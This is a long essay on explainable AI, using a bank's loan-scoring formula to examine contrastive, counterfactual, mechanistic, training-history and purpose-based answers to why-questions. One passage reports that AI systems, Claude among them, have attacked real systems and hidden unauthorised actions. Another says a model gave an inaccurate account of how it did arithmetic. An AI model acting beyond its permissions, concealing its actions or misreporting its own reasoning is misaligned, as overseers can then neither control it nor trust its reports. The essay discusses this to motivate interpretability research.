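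A group of researchers from computer science, philosophy and technology assessment has argued that almost all XAI algorithms answer one question, which is narrower than most of the questions people ask. They also argue that applying such an algorithm doesn't necessarily make a model explainable, and that explainability doesn't necessarily lead to trust, though both are commonly assumed. Someone who understands a model may be unable to convince anyone else that its decisions are acceptable, and people may trust a model without any explanation because it has a good record or comes from a reputable maker. The group therefore sets trust aside and looks at the questions themselves.

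They imagine an email user called Alice, whose spam filter has just marked a message as spam. The filter is a model trained on examples of spam and normal mail. The table lists the seven questions they think she could reasonably ask and their view of each.

| Alice's question | What they think an answer requires | Do XAI algorithms answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the filter mark this message as spam? | The choices of data and model that led to this filter | No, since they usually ignore how developers made the model |
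| How does the filter tell spam from other mail? | The attributes it uses and the function that combines them | Yes |
| What separates the two labels in the training data? | A few simple rules that fit the examples | Only as a by-product of the previous answer |
| How does the filter work? | The whole procedure for training it | No, for the same reason as the first question |
| Does it work like her old filter? | A comparison of the two functions | The answer is trivial, because complex models hardly ever work alike |
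| Why does it disagree with her about this message? | A comparison with her own reasoning | Also trivial, because they expect a complex model to differ from her |
| What distinguishes spam from normal email? | A definition that people accept | No, because this concerns the world and not the model |

Only the second question remains, and the group restates it for any model: how can one represent the model as a simple function of interpreted attributes? An interpreted attribute is one that people can understand and discuss, such as the sender's address or the number of words. A technical attribute may have no meaning to people. For example, the filter might turn each email into a long list of numbers and rely on one that doesn't match anything people have a word for.

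Answering the restated question involves two difficulties. The first is approximation. A simple function is easier to understand than a complex model but usually imitates it less accurately, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up. The second is translating technical attributes into interpreted ones. This is easy if the filter uses a digit that is 1 whenever an email contains the word "money". It is harder if the filter uses a number that only tends to rise when "money" appears, because someone has to discover the connection. If the number matches no human concept, translation may be impossible.

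Image models usually involve both difficulties. A short function of individual pixels would approximate the model badly, so researchers have to translate pixels into shapes and objects before they simplify the model. The group thinks that researchers have made more progress with approximation than with translation, and that doing both together is still an open problem.

The bank's formula is already a simple function of interpreted attributes. If the group is right, showing the refused applicant the formula would give her everything that XAI algorithms normally provide. She would still not know whether the formula predicts repayment, or why the bank thinks it is fair. The argument therefore helps correct the claim that an XAI algorithm will deliver fairness or trust.

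The argument is less convincing on Alice's first question. The group dismisses it by reading "why" as a request for the history of the filter, but they also acknowledge a reading that could be answered by changing a few words of the message until the filter accepts it. Existing algorithms can supply this kind of answer, called a counterfactual explanation. Because it doesn't simplify the whole filter, it fits awkwardly under the one question they kept. Alice's disagreement with the filter also deserves a better answer than that complex models differ from people. If she was expecting an invoice and learned that the filter had reacted to the word "invoice", she would know why her judgment of this message differed from the filter's output.

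### Do the methods answer only how-questions?

Most current XAI methods mostly answer what-questions. How-questions, as Zednik defines them, are about the steps between a model's input and output. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches can all work without any information about those steps. Relevance propagation uses the steps but usually reports only its result for the inputs. Of the methods here, only mechanistic interpretability aims to establish the steps themselves. Critics often say that XAI explains how models work but leaves why-questions unanswered. By Zednik's definition, the first part of that claim overstates what most methods explain.

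Whether the methods answer why-questions depends on the meaning of "why". Zednik uses it to refer to the regularity in the world that a model tracks, and thinks that heatmaps can sometimes reveal this regularity. If a network classifies an image as a 2 and the highlighted pixels look like a handwritten 2, the heatmap shows that the network gave this answer because the image depicts a 2. In the story about the tanks, a heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds. Zednik accepts that this works only when people can recognise what the highlighted parts depict, and that models often rely on patterns too subtle or complex for people to recognise.

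He seems right about handwriting, but only because people already know what a 2 looks like and can compare it with the heatmap. Nobody can look at "1 year at current address" on a loan application and see whether it is associated with repayment. Suppressor variables cause problems with images too. A network might subtract the brightness of a blank corner from the rest of the picture, so a heatmap could highlight the corner even though it contains no part of the digit.

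*A Mathematical Philosophy* defends a different sense of "why". It treats a scientific explanation as an answer to why something happened, and a mechanistic explanation as one that traces an unbroken chain of causes. This is correct for the causal sense of "why". If someone asks why Claude invented an answer in Anthropic's experiment, the feature the researchers activated is a good answer. But the definition excludes explanations by purpose, so even a perfect mechanistic account would not explain what the bank hopes to achieve by counting years at an address.

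The paper also argues, more ambitiously, that a network that performs well on new cases has learned some of the structure in its training data, and that this structure comes from the world. It concludes that the network's workings contain an implicit explanation of its predictions, and that researchers should base their belief in a prediction on the content of that explanation as well as on the model's record. For the loan, the record of earlier borrowers seems to be better evidence, since the formula alone does not reveal who repays. Knowing the mechanism could still help the loan officer judge when that record has gone out of date. If a change in the law forced many reliable tenants to move, he would know that the formula would soon underrate them.

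Rabiza responds to an earlier objection that neural networks are not mechanisms. Some philosophers require a mechanistic explanation to specify every causally relevant part, and a network is an abstract calculation that can run on many kinds of hardware. He replies that an account can leave out the hardware and still be a useful sketch of a mechanism, since engineers rarely need those details to evaluate or improve a model. The philosopher Kathleen Creel doubts that a map of a network helps when its working parts are tiny, simple and extremely numerous. Rabiza replies that circuits and features are larger units that people can understand. The curve detectors support this reply, although they make up a small part of one image model.

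Rabiza's defence also covers some questions about contrast and purpose. If researchers know what a part does, they can predict how the output would differ without it. They can also say what the part is for. A curve detector, for example, supplies information that later layers use to recognise objects. But this is a purpose within the network. To find out why the bank counts years at an address, an engineer would have to ask the people who decided to count them or read their records.

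Current methods can often identify causes and contrasts, so the critics are wrong about those senses of "why", but they are largely right about the others. None of these methods can establish by itself whether a pattern holds in the world, what a bank wants from its model, or whether a refusal is acceptable. They also reveal little about how training produced a particular weight, although some researchers are now working on that.

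Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from trying to fully understand models, a how-question on a very large scale, towards more immediate safety work. According to Lindsey, part of the reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to find the root causes of such behaviour, including which features of the situation influenced the model. The team also wants to anticipate how future training will affect models' conduct. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

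Researchers may be able to answer some why-questions about causes and training history without a complete account of how the model works. Suppose a model attacks a real computer system during what its developers intended as an exercise. If investigators find a signal that marks the system as part of the exercise, and the model stops attacking when they remove the signal, they have identified a cause of the attack, even if most of the network's computation remains unexplained.

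## What would a fuller answer to a why-question contain?

An investigator who finds the one signal that triggers a model's attack has answered a why-question, even though the answer leaves out nearly everything the model computed. A good answer to the refused applicant would also leave out most of the facts about her case. The bank needs to know what she is asking before it can choose which facts to include.

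### What a why-question consists of

The philosopher van Fraassen (1980) argues in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to be a theory of why-questions. In his analysis, three things determine which question someone is asking. The topic is the fact that puzzles them, such as the bank's refusal. The contrast class contains the topic and the alternatives that did not come true, called foils. The relevance relation is the kind of reason they want, such as a cause or a purpose. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* describes explaining, very roughly, as showing why the topic came true rather than the foils.

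Van Fraassen uses a ghost story to show why the relevance relation matters. A guest on a terrace asks why a nearby tower has to cast such a long shadow. His host says that he built it 175 feet high, one foot for each year since Marie Antoinette's birth, and that the height, the sun and the laws of geometry determine the shadow. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the host had murdered the woman he loved. He had vowed that the shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high. The physics is the same in both accounts, but the host explains the shadow by the tower's height, while the maid explains the height by the shadow the tower was meant to cast.

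Critics have objected that van Fraassen doesn't say what counts as a relevance relation. If any relation counts, an astrologer could explain the refusal by the position of Mars. Naik and Turán (2020) report this objection in *Explanation from Specification*, but they see the gap as an opportunity and suggest that users specify the kind of explanation they want before anyone designs an algorithm to produce it. For example, a chemist whose neural network classifies molecules might ask for explanations that are parts of the molecule, and an algorithm would then look for a small part that carries a lot of information about the output. This helps when users know what they want, but it doesn't rule out the astrologer's explanation. Causal explanations can be tested more strictly, by asking whether changing the supposed cause would change the outcome.

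Some questions need correcting before anyone answers them. In van Fraassen's terms, a question presupposes whatever all its direct answers imply, and a corrective answer denies one of these presuppositions. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and not her neighbour, who she believes has the same payment record, the bank should tell her that the records differ. If she says she never missed a payment, the bank may have to correct its file instead.

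In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, another chapter of the same book, van Fraassen calls "explains" radically context-dependent. *What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) criticises a strong version of this view, in which context helps determine whether an explanation is true by fixing both the relevant factors and the contrast. The bank needs only the weaker claim that the applicant's situation determines what she is asking, since a missed payment deducts 3 points no matter who asks about it. Van Fraassen also points out that caring more about one sort of question is no reason to think that a theory which answers it is more likely to be true.

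### Three foils for one refusal

Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He concludes that when people ask why an event P happened, they want to know why P happened rather than some other event Q, which is often what they expected. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom he cites, distinguish contrasts between two properties of one thing, between two things, and between two times. The applicant could ask about all three. Last year she earned the same, had no missed payments and had only just moved in, so she would have scored 2 × 3 − 0 + 0 = 6.

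| The applicant's question | Scores compared | Inputs that differ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the bank refuse me and not approve me? | 4 and the pass mark of 6 | None, as there is no second application | Her income, her missed payment or her time at the address |
| Why did it refuse me when my neighbour scored 7? | 4 and 7 | Missed payments | The missed payment |
| Why did it refuse me now, when I scored 6 last year? | 4 and 6 | Missed payments and years at the address | The missed payment |

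The question in the top row has several answers because a change to any one of the three inputs could have brought her to 6, and the formula doesn't single out one of them as the real explanation. Comparing her with her neighbour leaves only one answer. He earns the same and moved in when she did, so neither fact can explain why the bank treated them differently. "You only earn 30,000" is true, and her income does limit her score, but the same is true of him. Miller makes the same point about a woman who opens a door because she is hot. Her being hot explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead.

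Two inputs have changed since last year. The extra year at her address added 1 point and the missed payment took away 3, so only the missed payment can explain the lower score. If she had not missed the payment, she would now have 7 points.

Contrastive explanations differ from counterfactual ones, though writers on XAI often treat them as equivalent. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that the answer to "why P rather than Q?" has to be a fact, whereas a statement of what would have brought about Q is hypothetical. "You missed a payment and your neighbour did not" is a fact, while "You would have got the loan on an income of 40,000" describes something that didn't happen and doesn't explain why your neighbour's result was different.

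A foil is most useful when it closely resembles the actual case. Miller quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton, who says that the fact and the foil need largely similar histories for the differences to stand out. Suppose the applicant compares herself with a cousin who earns 60,000, has missed two payments and has lived at the same address for five years. The cousin scores 12 − 6 + 5 = 11. He gets 6 more points than she does for income and 4 more for time at his address, but loses 3 for his extra missed payment. The bank can list these differences, but none stands out as the explanation.

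People often leave the foil unstated. Miller says listeners are good at inferring it from language and tone. An automated letter cannot do this, but the bank could ask the applicant what she had expected and why. If she says she passed last year, the bank will know which comparison to make.

Van Bouwel and Weber don't accept that every why-question has a foil. They argue that some people just want to know how a fact fits into the world, usually out of curiosity, and that a good answer would trace an unbroken chain of causes. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* considers a possible example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?", and suggests that even this can be rephrased as a contrast. But according to Lipton, asking why P happened rather than not-P amounts to asking for all the causes of P. The two sides would therefore give much the same answer to such a question, so their disagreement makes little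 practical difference. An auditor who asks what produced the score of 4 should get the whole calculation, whether or not the question counts as contrastive.

### Why people want only a few causes

Even the answer "the missed payment" selects from many causes. The applicant's bank card may have expired, her phone company reported the missed payment, somebody gave such payments a weight of −3, and the manager set the pass mark at 6. Miller finds that people rarely expect a complete list and are good at picking out one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number. He therefore distinguishes explanation from causal attribution, the process of extracting a chain of causes and displaying it. In his view, much of XAI stops at causal attribution, and lay users can't be expected to turn the chain into an explanation themselves.

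Contrast makes it easier to select which causes to mention. An explanation of why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider only needs to mention the six legs, because spiders have eight. Explaining what makes it a beetle at all would also require facts about its wings and eyes. But a contrast can still leave more than one cause to choose from. The expired card and the weight of −3 both contributed to the difference between the applicant and her neighbour, and she may care about only one of them.

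The factors people choose also depend on how they frame the event. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings on this. When asked what caused a crash, people tend to name something associated with crashes, such as a drunk driver. When asked how things could have turned out differently, they tend to pick something controllable, such as the victim's route home. Similarly, the bank might say that a missed payment caused the refusal and then advise the applicant to stay at her address. The advice may be sound, but it doesn't explain what distinguished her from her neighbour.

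If the bank tells her that it refuses most people with a missed payment, she still won't know whether the missed payment made the difference in her case. Miller reports that people find such statistical generalisations unsatisfying without a causal explanation.

The bank could also mislead her through its choice of which causes to mention. Miller suggests that when the aim is to win someone's trust, it may sometimes be better to give a less likely explanation that the person finds more convincing. He acknowledges that the explainer and the listener then have different goals. This would be a bad policy for a refused applicant. The bank might prefer to mention her income, which she can't dispute, and leave out a missed payment that she might show to be an error. The cause it selects should make a difference to the comparison she asked about, and she should be able to ask what it left out.

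### From one cause to a rule

Someone can know a cause and still understand very little. Páez describes a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming but couldn't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a huge volcanic eruption. Similarly, if the bank tells the applicant only that her missed payment was decisive, she won't know whether a second missed payment would matter or whether a higher salary could make up for the first.

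The philosopher James Woodward built an influential account of explanation around such what-if questions. On this account, an explanation combines a generalisation about how the outcome changes when the cause changes with a statement of the cause's actual value. The generalisation has to give the right outcome for the actual case and for at least one case in which a different value of the cause would have produced a different outcome. One explanation is deeper than another if it correctly answers more what-if questions.

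The bank could give the applicant a one-sentence generalisation: after one year at an address, a person needs an income of 25,000, plus 15,000 for each missed payment. She can then work out that she needed 40,000, would have needed only 25,000 with a clean record, and would need 55,000 after another missed payment. If the bank had told her only that she would have got the loan on 40,000, she might have wrongly inferred that 40,000 is the minimum for everyone, although her neighbour got a loan on 30,000.

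This suggests that single counterfactuals explain well only when they lead people to the right rule, but the evidence is mixed. In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues tested explanations of a system that advises on insulin doses. Participants who saw two contrasting examples for each decision were no better than those with no explanation at identifying the decisive factor or predicting the system's advice. Participants who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the advice, perhaps because each rule covered only one decision. But Gyevnar and colleagues cite other experiments in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions. In one experiment they describe, a program judged whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit, and participants found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones. One counterfactual may have been enough to bring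 the rule to mind there because most people already know that drinking less lowers the alcohol in their blood, whereas they are less likely to know a rule about insulin.

A generalisation should also be at the right level of detail. "The bank refused you because you missed your phone bill in March" suggests that missing an electricity bill in May would have been fine. "Because of an adverse factor in your application" covers both missed bills but gives the applicant almost no information. "Because you missed a payment" covers the cases that the bank's formula treats alike and no others.

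A short rule will usually only approximate an opaque model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares most XAI methods to scientific models, which are accurate only within certain limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example from Miller in which an observer takes a creature with six legs and four wings for a bee. Learning that it has three wings wouldn't change the observer's mind, since a bee can lose a wing, but two wings might suggest a fly. To believe it was a spider, the observer would want to see eight legs and no wings. A single number for the importance of wings can't capture these differences. They therefore think that people can rely on an approximate model only if they know where it stops being accurate.

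Páez is more tolerant of approximation. An engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though that physics is strictly speaking false. But Páez thinks genuine counterfactual reasoning requires knowing how a model works, so people who change its inputs and watch the outputs only collect weak generalisations. This seems too strict about individual cases. If the bank reruns a neural network with an income of 40,000 and the network approves the applicant, the bank knows what the network would have done with that input. Páez is right that the bank can't safely extend the result to cases it hasn't tried.

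### How training produced the behaviour

The rule does not explain why a missed payment costs as much as 15,000 of income. If staff chose the weights, the bank can ask them. Suppose instead that a computer fitted the weights to records of past borrowers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, name four components of a deep learning system, and any of them could be part of the answer here too:

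- The data are the records of past borrowers, which may come from an unusual period or cover only people whom the bank had already approved.
- The task is the measure of error that training reduces. A bank that counts late repayment as failure may get a different weight from one that counts only loans nobody repaid.
- The architecture is the form of the function. A formula with one weight for missed payments has to treat last month's the same as one from five years ago.
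- The learning rule determines how the computer adjusts the weights, including where they start and how large the steps are.

In its simplest form, the learning rule is: new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error. The slope is how fast the error rises as the weight rises. If the weight on missed payments is −2, the learning rate is 0.1 and the slope is 10, the new weight is −2 − 0.1 × 10 = −3. Training a neural network repeats this many times for every weight.

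Developers can record all of these adjustments. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning is hard to develop because the learning process is complex, not because any of it is hidden. But a complete log would be a poor answer for the applicant, who could see from it that the slope was 10 but not what about the borrowers made it 10.

The what-if test also works here. Suppose half of the bank's records come from a recession, when many people with a missed payment lost their jobs and defaulted. The bank could refit the formula without those records. If the weight on missed payments changed from −3 to −1 and the other weights stayed the same, the applicant would score 6 − 1 + 1 = 6 and get the loan. The recession would then be part of the reason for her refusal, although it appears nowhere in her file or in the formula.

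Training data can also explain odd behaviour in larger models. Brendel described an image classifier in 2019 that recognised the tench, a fish, partly by the fingers holding it. Almost all its training pictures of tench showed someone with a catch. A study of the classifier's circuits might show how it detects fingers, but the training pictures explain why it relied on fingers instead of fins. They also point to a possible remedy, adding pictures of tench in water. The same kind of explanation would apply to a hiring system that rejects women because its training data contained few women in the job.

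Simon and colleagues think a general theory of training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. Researchers can already use simple mathematical laws to predict how a model's performance will improve as it grows, and can tune a learning rate on a small model and transfer it to a large one. They also have a good explanation of why some classifiers represent their categories in a very regular geometric arrangement at the end of training. The advance most relevant to why-questions is theory's contribution to data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples influenced a model's outputs.

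The theory cannot yet predict which patterns in natural data a network will learn, or define precisely what a feature is. Some researchers already study why particular mechanisms form during training, but Simon and colleagues think much of that work remains. They also expect that extending the theory to large language models will take considerable time. They hope to see their main open problems solved within a decade, which may be optimistic because they work on the theory. They do admit, though, that theory plays little part in everyday practice today.

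Even a successful theory might not answer the applicant's question. Learning mechanics mainly describes overall quantities such as average error, and Simon and colleagues expect it to be too low-level to deal with meaning on its own. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and want the two fields to work together. For now, the most direct way to find out why a model learned something is to retrain it on altered data, which takes moments for a model with three weights but can be extremely expensive for one with billions.

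### Explanation by purpose

Someone trained the formula to serve a purpose for the bank. A functional, or teleological, explanation explains a thing by its purpose or goal. In an example Páez takes from the psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld, an alarm clock beeps because a circuit has connected its buzzer to the power, and also because its owner wants to wake up at a certain time. Mechanistic understanding covers the parts and processes, while functional understanding covers what the beeping is for.

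Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld argue that people can understand a thing's function while ignoring its mechanism. Functional reasoning seems to take less mental effort, and it leads people to expect things with the same function to share other properties. Someone who knows what a thing is for can also tell when it has failed. For example, counting years at an address to predict repayment fails if people who have recently moved repay as reliably as anyone else.

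Purposes can also help answer what-if questions in many circumstances. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of someone who intends to drive home. If the usual road is closed, the driver will take another, so the intention predicts the arrival better than any list of turns. Similarly, if a new law stopped the bank from counting years at an address, its wish to avoid losses would probably lead it to look for another sign of stability, such as years in a job. This prediction is about the bank and its staff, not the formula. Whether a model can have reasons of its own is a separate question.

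### An experiment with self-driving cars

Gyevnar and colleagues tested whether people like explanations by purpose when the system is a complex machine. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each featuring a blue car. In one, the car turns a corner and stops for pedestrians who had been hidden behind a building. In the first study, 54 people each watched seven animations, learned where the car was going and wrote four texts about each. One text just described what the car did. The prompts for the others were roughly as follows:

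- Purpose: explain why the car took these actions over different ones to reach its goal.
- Mechanism: explain how events influenced the car to take these actions.
- Counterfactual: describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently.

Gyevnar and colleagues told half the writers that the car was self-driving and described it to the other half as just a car. In the second study, 382 new participants rated the 986 usable texts from these three prompts. Each participant rated 13 texts about one animation on five-point scales. The researchers combined the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into one measure of quality.

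| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Texts written to the purpose prompt are better than counterfactual ones | Confirmed, but texts written to the mechanism prompt did equally well |
| Texts are more satisfying when they seem to mention more goals or intentions | Confirmed, and this was the best predictor of both quality and trust |
| With equal mention of goals, explanations of autonomous cars are less satisfying than explanations of human drivers | Rejected, with no significant difference |

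An explanation that the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians" scored 4.8 out of 5. A mechanistic text about the same scene, which mentioned the waiting pedestrians and the sharpness of the turn, scored 4.78. In the statistical analysis, both prompts had a small advantage over counterfactual texts, 0.09 for purpose and 0.10 for mechanism. There was only weak evidence that either made people more willing to trust an explanation. The experiment therefore supports including purposes in explanations, but not leaving out mechanisms. Of the rated texts, 73% contained at least two kinds of explanation.

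The comparison with counterfactuals may also have been unfair. The purpose and mechanism prompts asked for explanations, but the counterfactual prompt asked for changes to the scene, so it is not surprising that people found the counterfactuals less satisfying as explanations. The purpose prompt also included a contrast ("over different actions"), which may partly account for its advantage.

The third result is less informative than it looks, because only the writers received different descriptions of the car. Every rater answered questions that called it a self-driving car. The study shows that texts about "a car" and "a self-driving car" got similar ratings, but it did not compare raters' judgments of a human driver with other raters' judgments of a machine.

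Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people liked rather than whether the explanations helped anyone predict the car's behaviour. All the participants were in the United States, and driving is familiar to most adults. They also warn that a company could draw attention away from the people who designed its car by describing a crash in terms of what the car "wanted".

They suggest that a refused credit applicant may reasonably expect an explanation in terms of the bank's financial goals. That seems fair, but the experiment offers little support for it, because a scoring formula is more like the alcohol test, where people preferred counterfactuals, than like a car moving through traffic. The applicant would probably want to know about both her missed payment and the bank's purpose in penalising it.

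### Does a purpose explain what the model does?

Páez objects that aiming for functional understanding partly gives up on explaining why a model does what it does. He compares it to trusting an oracle. A model that worked well on past data may fail when circumstances change, and someone who knows only its purpose and record can't tell whether it relies on the right patterns. Explanations designed to suit users' expectations may also be too simple. If the model causes harm, investigators can't assign responsibility without finding out what went wrong inside it. Páez accepts that none of this matters much for film recommendations, where mistakes do little harm.

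The alarm clock example shows why the objection matters. If the clock beeps at three in the morning when its owner set it for seven, "to wake its owner at the right time" no longer explains the beeping, and somebody has to look at the circuit. Similarly, if the bank's system refused an applicant because it had stored a negative number incorrectly, the bank's wish to avoid losses would still be real but would not explain the refusal.

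However, Páez uses "functional understanding" to cover both knowing a model's purpose and knowing which inputs go with which outputs. His comparison with an oracle fits someone who knows only the second. The best defence of explanations that cite purposes is that purposes can be causes. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car stops because it has calculated that carrying on would have worse consequences. If so, avoiding a collision is part of how the car selects its actions, and engineers can test this by blocking one safe route and seeing whether the car finds another. An explanation that passes such tests gives people some information about the mechanism, though in less detail than a description of the mechanism itself.

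The reply works less well for the loan formula, which adds three numbers and does not compare consequences. The bank's purpose explains why staff built the formula and chose its inputs, but the weights explain the score. A functional explanation therefore needs to identify whose purpose it describes and include evidence that the system serves that purpose. Páez's objection stands unless the explanation includes this evidence, which allows it to add something that the mechanism leaves out.

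### A checklist for the answer

The table lists what a full answer would specify and applies it to the applicant's comparison with her neighbour, assuming that the bank fitted its formula to past records. The first three rows show which of the remaining rows she needs.

| What to specify | The applicant's case | How the bank could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact, and whether the question assumes anything false | It refused her with a score of 4 | Confirm the entries in both files |
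| The foil | It would approve her neighbour, who scored 7 | Ask her what she had expected |
| The kind of reason she wants | A cause, a purpose or something else | Ask what she wants to do with the answer |
| The cause that makes the difference | Her missed payment, which cost 3 points | Remove it and run the formula again |
| A rule, and where it holds | After one year at an address, 25,000 plus 15,000 for each missed payment | Try other incomes and payment records |
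| The training history | Past records, the measure of error and the design of the formula | Change one of these and fit the weights again |
| The purpose, and whose it is | The bank wants to avoid losses | Compare repayment by similar borrowers with and without a missed payment |

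## When does asking why mean asking for a justification?

Suppose the refused applicant has checked the bank's arithmetic and accepts it. The entries in her file are correct, and she knows that her missed payment separates her from her neighbour. She still asks the loan officer why years at an address should count at all. Repeating that each year adds 1 point wouldn't answer her, because she already knows that. She wants the bank to give a good reason for the rule, or drop it if there is none.

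The refused applicant's loan may depend on the answer. Without the rule, the average applicant, who has lived at the same address for three years, would lose 3 points, so the bank might lower its pass mark from 6 to 3. The refused applicant would then score 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3 and get the loan.

### Causes, reasons and justifications

The cause of an output is whatever brought it about. The applicant gained 1 point for her address because the formula multiplied 1 year by a weight of 1. Philosophers distinguish causes from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acted on because they seemed to favour the action. The staff who chose the formula's inputs may have believed that settled people repay more reliably. A normative reason is a fact that actually favours the action. If the staff's belief was false, they had a motivating reason for the rule but no corresponding normative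 one.

A justification consists of reasons that make a decision acceptable, and one true reason may not be enough. Even if settled people repay more reliably, the rule may be unfair to tenants whose landlords rarely renew leases. An output can also have a cause but no motivating reason. When the faulty system stored −2 as 0 and approved the applicant, nobody had treated anything as a reason to approve her.

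Specialists in AI regulation make a similar distinction. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 of them for *Two Means to an End Goal*. The participants sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or challenge decisions, and discussed a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm from the viewpoint of a fictional claimant it had flagged. Schmude and colleagues distinguish descriptive explainability, which concerns how a system works, from normative explainability, or justifiability, which concerns the norms and reasons behind its decisions and use. One participant said that a descriptive explanation does not show that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit".

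Their second category combines the reason that motivated a decision with the question of whether that reason is good. The applicant needs to keep these apart. If a bank honestly tells her why it counts years at an address, it has given her its motivating reason, but she may still think the reason is bad.

### Does a responsible decision need the system's reasons?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think AI systems should give reasons for their recommendations, much as a human adviser would. Their argument starts from responsibility, in the sense of being a fair target for praise or blame:

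1. When a decision wrongs someone, somebody should be responsible for it. Decision-makers then have an incentive to take care, and the wronged person has someone who can admit the wrong and make amends.
2. If a system decides alone, there is often nobody to blame. Many people contributed to it, perhaps none of them could have foreseen the mistake, and they may have built the best system possible.
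3. A person should therefore usually make the final decision, using the system only for recommendations.
4. People are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing.
5. Someone who follows an unexplained recommendation may not be in that position.
6. Reasons are an especially good way to put them in it.

Step 4 depends on how we describe the action. Suppose the bank gives the loan officer the final say, and a new system recommends refusing an applicant because of her district, where most residents belong to one ethnic group. If the officer has good reason to trust the system and doesn't know that her district affected the recommendation, he knows that he is refusing her but not that he is discriminating against her. If the system reports that her district counted heavily, he can become suspicious and check how it rates similar applicants from other districts.

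Disagreements between the officer and the system further support step 5. Suppose he would lend to the applicant because she has a steady job, but the system recommends refusal. The system may be faulty, or it may have found a pattern he missed. The argument's defenders think that without an explanation he cannot tell which, so his decision will be arbitrary whether he follows the system or not. They also say that when he and the system agree, the recommendation is pointless because he would have made the same decision anyway.

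This leaves out track records. Suppose officers have overruled the system's refusals 100 times and 80 of those borrowers failed to repay. Following the system in the next disagreement would then be a sensible bet. The system's agreement with an officer also has some value as a second opinion. But the officer could not tell from a good record whether this particular refusal is discriminatory, so the first line of support for step 5 still holds.

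The case for step 6 is that reasons help people find out what they disagree about. The officer may dispute a fact the system used, such as how long the applicant has had her job, and he can check it. Or he may accept the facts but disagree with how the system weighs them. Suppose the applicant's savings were a gift from her parents. The system might ignore the savings because they no longer show that she is careful with money, or it might treat the gift as a sign of financial trouble and count it against her. A counterfactual explanation, "she would have passed if she had saved the money herself", is compatible with both treatments, even though the officer might accept the first and reject the second.

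He could find out which is happening without asking the system for a reason. If an otherwise identical applicant with no savings gets the same score, the system is ignoring the gift, and if that applicant scores higher, it is counting the gift against her. He needs to know which facts mattered and how they combined, and a suitable causal explanation can supply that information.

### Can a model have reasons?

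The defenders of reason explanations use "reason" loosely. They say a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output, even if the system isn't aware of anything. They suggest finding these reasons by building a simpler model that behaves like the original in similar cases, as LIME does.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects this proposal. Graff considers two families of views about what a reason explanation is, and argues that XAI fails to fit either:

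- On causal and dispositional views, a reason explanation refers to states that produce an action or dispose someone towards it. But a person who acts for a reason also takes something to count in favour of the action. It is unclear how the internal states of a black-box model could amount to that attitude.
- On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives it must be able to answer further questions accurately about what the decision-maker thinks worthwhile, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable beliefs and concerns. Black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions.

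The loan officer could meet the second set of conditions. If he refused someone for moving too often, he could add that such borrowers are harder to trace and that his job is to protect the bank's money. The formula contains a weight of 1 but nothing that explains why moving often matters. The people who chose to count years at an address could explain it, but they would be giving their own reasons.

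Part of this dispute is about what "reason" means. If a reason is just information that affected an output, then a model has reasons and feature attribution can identify some of them. If having a reason requires caring about something, attribution will never show that a model has one. Graff's first objection is also only that the connection is unclear, so someone might still explain it.

The practical disagreement is about how people react to the word "reason". Graff thinks that talk of reasons could create false expectations and lead users to rely on models too much. This seems plausible, because an officer who hears "the system's reason" may assume that the system weighed the case as a colleague would. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of officers the same facts, labelled "reasons" for one group and "inputs that changed the score" for the other, and comparing how often each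 group follows bad recommendations. Until someone does, "inputs that changed the score" is the safer label, because officers still get the information they need to take responsibility, without any suggestion that the system shares it.

A language model makes the question harder because it can answer follow-ups. If it refuses an applicant for moving too often, it can then cite the need to trace borrowers and protect the bank's money. This looks much more like what the interpretative view requires. But the view also requires the answers to be accurate about the decision-maker, and fluent answers are poor evidence of that. Claude, for example, gave a sensible account of carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers another way.

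Graff's conclusion therefore doesn't automatically apply to language models, but the burden of proof still falls on anyone who says that a language model refused the applicant for a reason. They should show that the stated consideration changed the output and that the model treats it similarly in other cases. Whether the model would then count as taking that consideration to favour a refusal depends on the same unsettled question about attitudes.

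A language model can report its reasons accurately without justifying its decision. If a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her surname and gives that as its reason, the explanation is faithful but the refusal is indefensible. The bank has to check separately whether the stated reason produced the decision and whether it is a good reason.

### Who has to prove what?

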